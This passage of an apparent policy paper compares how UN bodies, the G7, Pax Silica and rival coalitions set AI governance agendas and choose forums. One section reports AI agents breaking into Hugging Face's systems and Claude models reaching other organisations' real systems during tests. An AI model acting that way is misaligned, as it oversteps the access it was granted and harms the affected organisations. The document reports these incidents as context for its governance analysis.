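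The Security Council is a better test, because its mandate and five permanent members stay the same while the presidency rotates every month. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the Council's early meetings on AI. Britain and the United States called the formal ones. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting, outside the Council's official work, in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. Greece, France and South Korea organised another in April 2025 on using safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI to maintain peace.

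The Council's subject also changed within a single presidency. On 2 September 2026, three weeks before its meeting on loss of control, it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. By 24 November, under another president, it was discussing AI in targeting, drones and disinformation, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported.

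All these Council meetings concerned peace and security, as the mandate requires. Within that limit, the subject depends on who calls the meeting and what has happened recently, so the Council's rules do not make any single AI risk dominant.

The Council's return to the subject of warfare in November may be a sign of a further tilt toward military AI, though one meeting is too little to establish a pattern. *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council's design suits cases where other states can identify an actor and attribute conduct to it. A drone strike usually fits that description better than an agent that escapes from a test with no hostile government behind it. The Council also has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and its permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. Without one, each discussion of loss of control needs a willing sponsor, whereas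 the Council's existing work on wars and sanctions regularly gives it occasions to discuss military AI.

Two groups of G7 ministers provide an even closer comparison, because they met within a week of each other in October. Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October, and EconoTimes reports that they planned exercises on AI risks in response to the growing digital links between financial services. Five days later, the digital ministers discussed loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and the protection of minors. The countries, the presidency and the recent news were the same, so the ministers' different responsibilities are the most likely explanation for their different agendas.

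Some selection remains even here, because governments send financial questions to finance ministers on purpose, so the two agendas may reflect a sensible division of labour. But each group will tend to see a new danger in terms of its own work. Finance ministers who hear about autonomous agents breaking into computers, for example, are likely to ask first what the agents could do to banks.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face changed

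The break-in lasted from 9 to 13 July. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. These incidents gave diplomats something specific to discuss.

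They did not introduce the subject. Yoshua Bengio had already warned the Security Council about loss of human control in September 2025, along with malicious use and the concentration of power, as the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records. He named much the same three dangers to the Council a year later, but with different evidence. In 2025 he argued that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions. In 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (Bengio) began with what companies' agents had done in recent months.

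The proposals became more practical too. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, and Altman called for fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments and experts to warn each other. Tanner and colleagues show that experts were already discussing incident reporting in July, prompted partly by a Californian law. The break-in probably moved this idea up the agenda by giving governments an example of an incident they might want reported.

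António Guterres's statements changed similarly. His proposals at the Global Dialogue on 6 July did not address frontier risk. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. By late November he was urging states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). The Secretary-General can give a speech without negotiating it with 193 governments, so he can change his priorities in response to events much faster than governments can agree on a resolution.

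AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations in 2022. Most of that increase could have happened well before the break-in in July 2026, because the 2022 debate took place before the release of ChatGPT. The count also covers any mention of AI, including hopes for economic growth. Measuring the effect of the break-in would require at least the 2025 figure and a separate count of statements about loss of control.

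Incidents affect agendas only once governments know about them and somebody explains what they mean. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The G7 summit at Évian took place after that incident, but its main AI text was about children. The Hugging Face incident had a named victim, a detailed timeline, an independent investigation and a UN panel prepared to write about it. It also became a diplomatic issue just as France was taking over the Council's presidency. A country less interested in the subject might have left it to the Scientific Panel.

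The summer's incidents helped to get loss of control discussed, but governments drew different conclusions about what to do. Barrot described the Council meeting as the first step in a slow but irreversible effort at international regulation. At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

### Signs of convergence

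Participants in the dialogue that Brookings hosted on 23 July thought different forums were converging on similar risks, partly because of the two scientific reports that Bengio helps to lead. Tanner and colleagues' list of shared subjects includes labour market disruption, biosecurity, people's autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Loss of control is not on the list, although one participant raised the recent breach at Hugging Face.

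If this impression is right, it counts against the claim that forums determine their agendas, because bodies with very different members were taking up the same problems. It also suggests that something other than the break-in influenced those agendas, since the scientists had finished both reports before July. But people who follow several forums and read the same reports may notice common themes more readily than differences in priority. Two forums can mention the same risks and still spend their time and money on different ones.

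### Studies that compare texts across forums

Counting what appears in forums' documents would be a better test than asking people who attend the forums, but few studies do this. The largest relevant study, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), covers 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to help with the initial coding, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

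All four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including education and skills, work, gender equality, climate policy and international cooperation, but their approaches differed. On bias, for example, APEC favoured controlled trials of new rules, while the African Union wanted datasets that represent African cultures. The study also found different specialities, such as cybersecurity in ASEAN and agriculture in the African Union.

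At face value, this is evidence that forums with different members and purposes can arrive at similar priorities. However, several of the themes, such as "digital economy" and "AI strategy and policy", are so broad that almost any policy document on AI would include them. The forums also share members, and Indonesia belongs to three of the four. More importantly for the choice between clubs and UN bodies, existing members control entry to all four forums, so the study has no universal body to compare them with. It also codes general themes instead of specific harms, and covers only the period before the Scientific Panel existed. The same project had earlier examined texts from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, so a combined analysis might be possible.

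Natorski covers more of the relevant forums with a different method, reading selected texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, NATO and a series of summits on military AI. He finds three ideas in common: that AI begins a new era, that its spread is inevitable, and that it brings both opportunities and dangers. These ideas are too general to show which risks a forum discusses. In his own examples, a General Assembly resolution and the Bletchley Declaration both balance promise against danger, but the resolution refers to unspecified "risks and challenges" while the declaration warns of catastrophic harm. Natorski also quotes examples without counting them, so his study cannot show how much attention each forum gives to a risk.

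Natorski also argues that states still make the decisive choices about agendas, negotiations and implementation, although companies and civil society groups take part in many of these processes. France's role in 2026 fits this argument well. The companies' agents caused the alarm and their executives spoke at the Council, but a government decided to call the meeting.

### A tilt of unknown size

The comparisons best support the middle claim, that forums tilt their agendas. The G7's priorities changed between May and October under the same members and presidency, which rules out the idea that a forum determines its dominant risks in advance. The idea that forums merely reflect their members is harder to reject, because France's new priorities appeared in both the Council and the G7 after it adopted them. But membership alone does not explain why the G7's finance and digital ministers differed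 that October, or why American objections could narrow the G7's wording on the environment to energy in May. Under majority voting, the other members could have kept the broader wording.

How strongly a forum shapes its agenda is unknown and probably varies. The Security Council's mandate rules out whole subjects, while the host of an AI summit has so much freedom that the summit's rules may have little effect on what is discussed.

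A study that settled the matter would have to compare the same government in several forums during the same period. Researchers could collect national statements and final texts from the G7, the OECD, the summits and the UN, and code each passage for specific harms such as loss of control, job losses or discrimination. Two people should code every passage independently, with the forum's name removed. The basic model would be:

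share = government's priorities at the time + forum effect + error

"Share" means the proportion of a government's statement that deals with a particular risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that France devotes 30% of its Council statement and 20% of its G7 statement to loss of control in the same month. If other governments show a similar gap, the forum effect is about ten percentage points. If France's share instead rises by 20 points in both forums after an incident, the forum cannot explain the increase.

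Governments can still choose when and where to speak, so the study should rely mainly on meetings with a fixed calendar, such as the G7 summit and the General Assembly's annual debate. The Security Council's presidency is also useful because it rotates in alphabetical order, regardless of incidents. Researchers could check whether, after an incident, the Council discusses loss of control more often if the country holding the presidency had already shown concern about it elsewhere.

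Statements and final texts would still not show the concerns that officials dropped because they expected a refusal. To find those, researchers would need early drafts and interviews with the people who prepared the meetings. Interviews about the Évian summit, for instance, could establish whether French officials ever considered proposing stronger public controls on AI, and whether they gave up the idea because they expected Washington to refuse.

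## How leading powers choose and switch forums

A government that expects a refusal in one forum can take the matter to another existing forum, move the rule-making elsewhere permanently, found a rival body, refuse to take part, or reopen the question later in the same organisation. These moves predate AI. Researchers learned how they work mainly from disputes over trade and patents, where governments reveal their preferences by filing complaints and signing treaties.

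### Picking a forum for its members

Forum shopping means choosing the existing forum most likely to give a state the result it wants. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, examined countries that could bring the same complaint to the WTO or to a regional body such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Busch argued that governments consider precedent as well as where their case is stronger, because a ruling that helps a country today may help another country bring a case against it later. When the United States objected to Canada's measures against foreign magazines in 1996, it went to the WTO, where a victory would also be useful against other members that protected their cultural industries. Mexico took a dispute over American protection for broom makers to NAFTA, which confined the precedent to three countries.

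AI forums seldom issue rulings, but negotiators reuse agreed wording much as they would cite a ruling. Any of the UN's 193 member states can quote a General Assembly resolution, even against the government that proposed it. A state may therefore accept a principle among allies but oppose it at the UN.

Nuclear weapons offer a possible example. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. In 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control and oversight where states build AI into nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. Given their 2022 promise, the three Western powers are unlikely to have objected to human control itself. They may have disliked other parts of the text, or the idea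 of the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

The United States backed the OECD as the home of the Global Partnership on AI partly because China was not a member, so governments could write principles there without Chinese delegates. Washington had at first resisted the French and Canadian plan for an international panel, but joined the partnership in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's misuse of technology. He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition at the UN. The OECD's experienced staff and its own AI Principles were probably also reasons for the choice.

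Four years later, under President Biden, the United States chose the most inclusive forum available, the UN General Assembly. It led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). American diplomats presumably wanted countries outside the existing clubs to accept their wording, and a club would have been little use for that. China followed with its own resolution in July 2024.

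### How patents moved into the trade talks

Regime shifting is more ambitious than forum shopping. It means moving an issue to another forum, or creating a new one, to change the rules made elsewhere. The standard example is intellectual property, which moved from a UN agency into trade negotiations.

In the early 1980s the main forum for patents and copyright was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each member has one vote and developing countries were in the majority. These countries used talks on revising the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty, to seek looser obligations, including more freedom to let local firms make a patented product without the owner's consent. Rich countries refused, and the talks ended without agreement. WIPO also had no practical way to make members obey its treaties.

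The United States then brought the subject into the Uruguay Round, a set of trade talks that began in 1986 under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Europe and Japan supported the move, and drug, software and entertainment companies lobbied for it. Many WIPO members also took part in the trade talks, so the move changed the mandate more than the membership. Developing countries had used WIPO to raise concerns about how patents affected their access to technology, while the trade talks focused on the sales that exporters lost to copying. Negotiators could also link patents to trade in unrelated goods, so a country might accept stronger patents in return for the chance to export more clothing or farm produce.

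Much of the pressure came from outside the talks. In 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian exports because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. At the end of the round, the United States and the European Community insisted on a single package and planned to withdraw from the old GATT. A country that rejected the patent rules would have lost its treaty guarantee of access to the two largest markets. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) calls this a "power play". In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the proposers had made the fallback worse, so other countries would accept terms much further from what they wanted.

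The resulting treaty, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), took effect in January 1995. It requires at least 20 years of patent protection, and a country that breaks it can face trade retaliation. Developing countries won extra time to comply, but not the looser rules they had sought at WIPO.

Weaker states can shift forums too. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) mostly describes how they did this after TRIPS. Developing countries and campaign groups took their objections to bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. There they produced reports and wording that treated strict patents as a problem, which they then used at the WTO. At Doha in 2001, trade ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health, which strengthened the position of governments that wanted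 cheaper AIDS medicines. But TRIPS stayed in force, and the United States later wrote stricter patent terms into trade agreements with individual countries.

Anyone who wanted to repeat the TRIPS strategy for AI would need something that other countries could not easily do without. In the 1990s, that was market access. The closest equivalent today is access to advanced chips and models, much of which the United States controls.

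### Who gains from having many forums

*The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argues that a fragmented system helps powerful states keep their advantage. These states can create bodies with narrow mandates, where weaker countries cannot trade support on one issue for concessions on another. They can also negotiate in one-off meetings, which give weaker countries little time to build lasting coalitions. If weaker countries gain influence anyway, a powerful state can move the subject to another forum. Nobody is held responsible for the fragmentation because it looks like an accident of history.

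AI governance partly resembles this. Each summit has a new host and guest list. A developing country might want to trade its support on frontier risk for better access to chips, but it can't easily do so if governments discuss the two subjects in separate forums and it has no seat in the one on chips. The argument is weaker as an account of intentions, because Britain, South Korea, France and India each designed a summit for their own reasons and no single government planned the sequence.

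Drezner (2009) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*. He argues that beyond some point, adding institutions makes states' behaviour less rule-governed, contrary to what is often assumed, because a state that dislikes one rule can usually find another that contradicts it. Finding and using such contradictions takes lawyers, diplomats and money, and great powers have more of all three.

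In Helfer's examples, however, developing countries also gained something by moving between forums. They needed a broad coalition and several years to do it, whereas the United States could open bilateral talks whenever it liked. Having more forums therefore seems to give every state more options, but it gives the strongest states many more.

### Pax Silica

A government can build a new forum when no existing one suits it. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. By its second summit, held in Washington in June 2026, it had 24 member countries, and 35 countries had endorsed a statement on AI, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Its members include Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan. Pax Silica is a club in the ordinary sense, because Washington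 founded it to work with trusted partners.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the Pax Silica initiative, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). One of its projects, Pax Pass, combines cargo checks with AI risk assessment to speed up shipments of valuable AI components, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported in early December that the United States and nine partners had supported more work on supply chains in a further declaration. The plans include a proposed $250 million fund and $50 million for the Panama project, though it is unclear how governments will finance and monitor them.

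The main danger on this agenda is members losing access to the materials and equipment needed for AI. Harm from the models themselves has no obvious place on it. Helberg told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A member could still raise loss of control over AI, but it would be asking a supply chain coalition to consider limits on the technology the coalition exists to promote.

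By August, the State Department had also prepared a letter telling the 35 countries behind the June statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Washington was going beyond forum shopping, in which a state picks a forum for itself, by trying to limit which forums other states could use.

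### China's own organisation

Beijing's framework was presumably the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 countries signed a treaty to create it. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026).

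China had until then put most of its public emphasis on the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, and its action plan of July 2025 again gave the UN a central role. Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation the same day China published the plan, so Beijing evidently saw no conflict between the two. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance.

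A government can have good reasons to support both a UN process and a separate organisation. At the UN, China can attract very broad support, as it did when more than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 resolution on capacity-building. But the General Assembly has little money for training or computing power, and China cannot direct how the UN spends it. A separate organisation could run such programmes from Shanghai, and China would be well placed to influence its staff and priorities. Far fewer countries signed the organisation's treaty than co-sponsored the resolution. Support may not have fallen, though, because co-sponsoring requires very little of a country, while a treaty usually needs approval at home and may bring membership fees.

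Whether the Shanghai body is a club depends on how countries join, not on its size or China's leadership. The UN itself began with 51 members. If any UN member state can join the Shanghai body by accepting its treaty, on the same terms as the founders, it is a universal body that most countries have not yet joined. If existing members vote on applicants, it is a club, even if they admit nearly everyone. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, is a club by this test. It has more than 100 members, but they vote on new applicants, and China holds just over a quarter of the voting power, enough to block the most important decisions.

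Founders would still have some practical advantages under open entry. They wrote the treaty, and later members would have to accept it largely as it stands. If a country joins after the first programmes begin, others may also have already chosen the priorities. Such advantages are common in clubs, but founding members of universal bodies often have them too.

Two of the founding members, Brazil and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Brazil was a guest at the G7's Évian summit, so the founders are not a neat bloc opposed to the West. Countries like these can reasonably join several forums to get training, investment and information from more than one side. Complying with an American demand to choose would mean giving up some of those benefits, which may be why Washington thought a letter was necessary.

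### Voting no and staying in the room

A state that cannot stop a forum from discussing a subject can refuse to support the outcome. The United States did this soon after leading the UN's first AI resolution. In 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI, but the next year it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

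Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Scientific Panel when the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Kratsios, by then the White House science adviser, repeated the objection to global governance at the Security Council in September.

The Arms Control Association links the votes of the American administration that took office in January 2025 to President Trump's aim of dominance in AI and to the industry's hostility to international controls. The UN's voting rules did not change, so they cannot explain the change in the US position. The earlier US decision to lead a UN resolution therefore shows little about what the United States will do under a different president.

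The United States still takes part in some UN meetings. A White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue, and Kratsios addressed the Council. This makes sense for a government that dislikes a forum but cannot close it. Its delegates can argue for narrower wording, and they can vote no to show that the United States does not feel bound by the result. A single no vote cannot block a General Assembly resolution. The United States can do more to limit a resolution's effects by withholding cooperation, because so many of the leading developers and so much of the computing power are American.

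Russia's position depends on the subject. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution on military AI in committee, while 165 countries voted for it and six, including Belarus and Ethiopia, abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Yet the Russian Federation (2026) wrote in a position paper that it "attaches great importance" to international consideration of the issue. Russia has long preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome it dislikes, which it cannot do in the General Assembly.

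On civilian AI, Russia has favoured the UN's new institutions. Senior foreign ministry officials gave "special attention" to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel when they planned how to defend Russian approaches to AI, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). These institutions suit Russia because it is outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022. In the General Assembly, it has the same vote as every other member and can appeal to many developing countries.

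| Vote at the UN | For | Against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, in committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | Against | Against |
| Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | Against | Did not oppose |
| Russian draft on civilian AI, in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | Against | For |

### Russia reopens the question

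The last vote in the table concerned a question that the Assembly appeared to have settled. In August 2025, all members let resolution 79/325, which set the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue, pass without a vote. In autumn 2026, Russia proposed another resolution on the same two institutions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

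Russia also took its draft to a different part of the UN General Assembly, the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, including development. The Assembly had adopted the 2025 resolution directly in plenary, under an agenda item on strengthening the UN system. All 193 members sit on the committee, so the move did not change who could vote. But a draft there naturally becomes a development text, and the AI divide fits the committee's mandate much better than frontier risk does.

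Russia presented the draft as a modest one, meant to take stock of the institutions' first year and confirm that member states supported them, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The draft affirmed the UN's central coordinating role in global discussion of AI and called for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger digital sovereignty and a narrower digital divide. It covered human rights but left out military uses. Neither Kommersant nor RAPSI mentions a provision on loss of control, although the Security Council had discussed that risk two months earlier.

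During the negotiations, other governments accused Russia of creating parallel talks, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, said his delegation had removed the most disputed passages.

The complaint about selective quotation was substantive. Governments never negotiated that summary, but any sentence a resolution repeats from it becomes the Assembly's own wording. Choosing which sentences to repeat would therefore have given Russia some control over what the first Dialogue had officially concluded.

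The complaint about parallel talks also followed an earlier compromise over resolution 79/325. A draft of that resolution had provided for governments to negotiate a declaration for the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The final version instead requires the second Dialogue's co-chairs to seek "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes this as the most significant change to the draft. Governments that had accepted the compromise had reason to be wary of adopting conclusions in a separate resolution before the second Dialogue met.

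The committee approved Russia's draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes these figures from a UN press release headed "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". RAPSI, Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42 abstentions. The draft still needs approval from the full Assembly, which is due to consider it in December.

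The delegations gave very different reasons for their votes:

| Delegation | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union (through Ireland) | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process too soon |
| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Their objections were mainly procedural |
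| Russia | For | It did not duplicate existing processes |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a meaningful role in making and using AI and in setting its rules |
| Mexico | For | Governments should respect the mandates already given to the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue |

Mexico and Canada voted on opposite sides but had fairly similar concerns. Zambia's concern was closer to Cuba's than to that of a government opposed to UN involvement. Counting all 79 votes as support for the UN and all 57 as opposition would therefore misrepresent many of those votes.

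Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Scientific Panel in February, so at least 55 of the 57 countries that rejected Russia's draft had not voted against the institution the draft was supposed to support. The EU could have made its complaint and still wanted the Global Dialogue to succeed on the terms agreed in 2025. Some governments may also have been reluctant to support any text led by Russia during its war in Ukraine, though EconoTimes does not include this among the reasons it reports.

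Chumakov gave a less generous explanation for the opposition. He said that Russia had not meant to split the consensus, and that some states did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. That may be true of some opponents, since several of the countries that voted against are home to large AI companies. It does not explain why so many developing countries declined to support the draft. The G77, the bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, has 134 members. Even if every yes vote except those of Russia, Belarus and Mexico came from the bloc, 58 of its members would still not have voted in favour.

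The vote was also unusually close for that meeting. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts, so holding one on AI was not itself a sign of unusual disagreement. But a draft on trade and development passed by 134 votes to three, and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to three. On trade, the United States objected to the choice of forum, arguing that the subject belonged in others, including the WTO.

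Russia's text won in committee, but it has much less authority than one adopted without a vote because fewer than half of the membership supported it. The Assembly had adopted the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 on civilian AI and the founding resolution of 2025 without a vote, which made it hard for any member to disown them. If the full Assembly adopts Russia's text, opponents can point to the tally whenever somebody quotes it, but supporters can still present it as the Assembly's position.

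### Speed, expertise and trust

A government may switch to a smaller forum because it can meet sooner, even if it has no wish to exclude anyone. World leaders agreed to create the Global Dialogue in September 2024, and delegates first met almost two years later. Pax Silica held two summits in little more than six months. A government worried about a chip shortage next year could reasonably prefer Pax Silica.

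Expertise is another good reason for choosing a forum. The United States prefers to discuss trade at the WTO partly because the WTO has trade specialists and a system for settling disputes, as well as to avoid the General Assembly. The OECD had already assembled specialists to define "AI system" and track national AI policies, and a new UN office would have needed years to reproduce that work.

Some information is also unsafe to share widely. A government that learns how an AI model broke into a common operating system cannot safely describe the flaw to 193 delegations before someone has repaired it. Koremenos and colleagues would expect states to restrict membership here, because states cannot be sure how every participant would use the information. The small group can include rivals. The United States and China, for example, have an arrangement between themselves on AI incidents.

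A government's conduct outside its preferred forum is some evidence of its motives. The United States' votes at the UN and the letter it prepared for its partners suggest that it wanted to limit what other forums did, as well as to move quickly. If it had wanted only speed, it could have worked through Pax Silica and let the Scientific Panel go ahead unopposed. China's behaviour is easier to reconcile with a benign motive, because it kept supporting UN work while founding its own organisation, but the new headquarters in Shanghai will also give it influence that it lacks in New York and Geneva. Russia can argue that weapons experts should discuss weapons and development diplomats should discuss the AI divide, but this arrangement also gives it a veto over discussions of weapons, the subject on which most of the Assembly disagrees with it.

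## Why developing states prefer universal membership, and where they differ

Few governments can found their own AI organisation, as the United States and China have done. Most developing countries can choose only between forums where they have a seat by right and forums where they need an invitation. The G77 prefers a seat by right. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the first Global Dialogue, calls the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI.

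The case for universal membership has four premises:

1. Countries affected by rules should help to make them.
2. Rules made in clubs reach non-members anyway, through markets, aid and technical standards.
3. Early rules are hard to change.
4. Equal votes and joint bargaining make up for weak individual power.

### A say for everyone affected

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the argument from fairness at the General Assembly in September 2026. She said that AI will affect every state, so it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. The G77 had told the Global Dialogue's co-chairs in May that it could not accept any approach that excluded most of the world's population.

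This is a strong argument against leaving countries out, but a weaker one for giving each country an equal vote. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Each Tuvaluan therefore has roughly 140,000 times as much say as each Indian, which is a problem if the aim is to give a say to the people affected. A club could also consult outsiders without admitting them, although the outsiders would then depend on the members' goodwill.

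Supporters sometimes exaggerate how many countries the clubs have left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part when the General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions in 2024. He may have meant talks outside the UN. An earlier count of seven selected initiatives outside the UN found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

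### Rules that reach non-members

A country can ignore a club's declaration and still be affected by its rules. A company that redesigns a product to comply with EU law may sell the same version everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. A donor that funds a ministry's project may expect the ministry to follow OECD guidance. Technical standards written by experts from a few countries can end up in contracts for cloud services.

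In November, President Macron argued in a video message reported by allAfrica that accepting the principles of the Paris call on AI security should be a condition for access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If large markets adopted that condition, the call could affect which models are sold in countries that had no part in writing it.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, warn that the EU's AI Act and the OECD and GPAI principles are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They cite critics who fear that such rules will fit local economies poorly and that regulators will be unable to enforce them. The G77 raised a similar concern on 13 May. It wanted national rules to be compatible so that countries could cooperate, but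 opposed using compatibility to impose standards that many countries lack the capacity to apply.

But some of Okolo and Raji's examples suggest that governments borrow selectively. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 shares some wording with the EU's AI Act but sorts risks differently, with separate categories for environmental damage and for threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. Unlike the EU's AI Act, a bill before Nigeria's parliament does not grade systems by risk. It also leaves out the OECD's principle on sustainability and inclusive growth. Foreign rules can also be useful. A country with three AI regulators benefits if European law has already made a company fix a biased product.

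Universal membership would not stop rules from spreading in this way. The EU's influence comes from the size of its market, which would be just as large if all 193 UN members agreed on principles. The United States also has influence that does not come from decisions made by a club. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, write that it shapes what other countries can do through its AI companies, cloud services and controls on chip exports.

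### Getting in early

Kanni Wignaraja of the UN Development Programme argues that Pacific countries should act now because the rules of AI "are still being written". IPS News quotes her as saying the region already knows how it feels to be on the wrong side of a divergence in climate, trade and debt. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the G77 before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise says that many governments have found unequal arrangements painful to correct and see the UN as a way to avoid depending on technology and rules they did not help develop.

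So far AI rules have not been especially hard to change. The OECD revised its principles twice in their first five years, though its own members made the revisions. Rules become hard to change when governments and companies base laws, contracts or treaties on them. This has happened fairly little in AI, which supports Wignaraja's point about timing.

However, the premise is also a reason for caution about universal rules, because 193 governments might find a bad rule even harder to correct than a club would.

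### The tax precedent

Developing countries have tried to move international tax out of a club after its rules had taken hold. Oweke cites this as an example of the same thinking that led countries to pursue AI governance through the UN.

The dispute is mainly about which country may tax a company that is based in one place and earns money in another. Treaties that follow the OECD's model, first drafted in 1963, generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. Suppose a streaming company earns $100 million a year from subscribers in a country where it has no office. Under such a treaty, that country would collect no income tax from the company, while a 5% tax on the payments would raise $5 million. Thousands of bilateral treaties contain similar rules, so a government can't easily solve the problem by changing its own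 law.

At a UN conference in Addis Ababa in 2015, developing countries asked for an intergovernmental tax body open to every state. Rich countries refused. The next year, the OECD instead opened its own process to non-members through a group called the Inclusive Framework. They could join "on an equal footing", but they had to accept minimum standards that the OECD and the G20 had already agreed. GPAI similarly requires candidates to adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation.

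In October 2021, 136 of the framework's 140 members backed a deal with two pillars, while Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join. Pillar One would let countries tax part of the profits that about 100 of the largest companies make from customers in their markets. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals.

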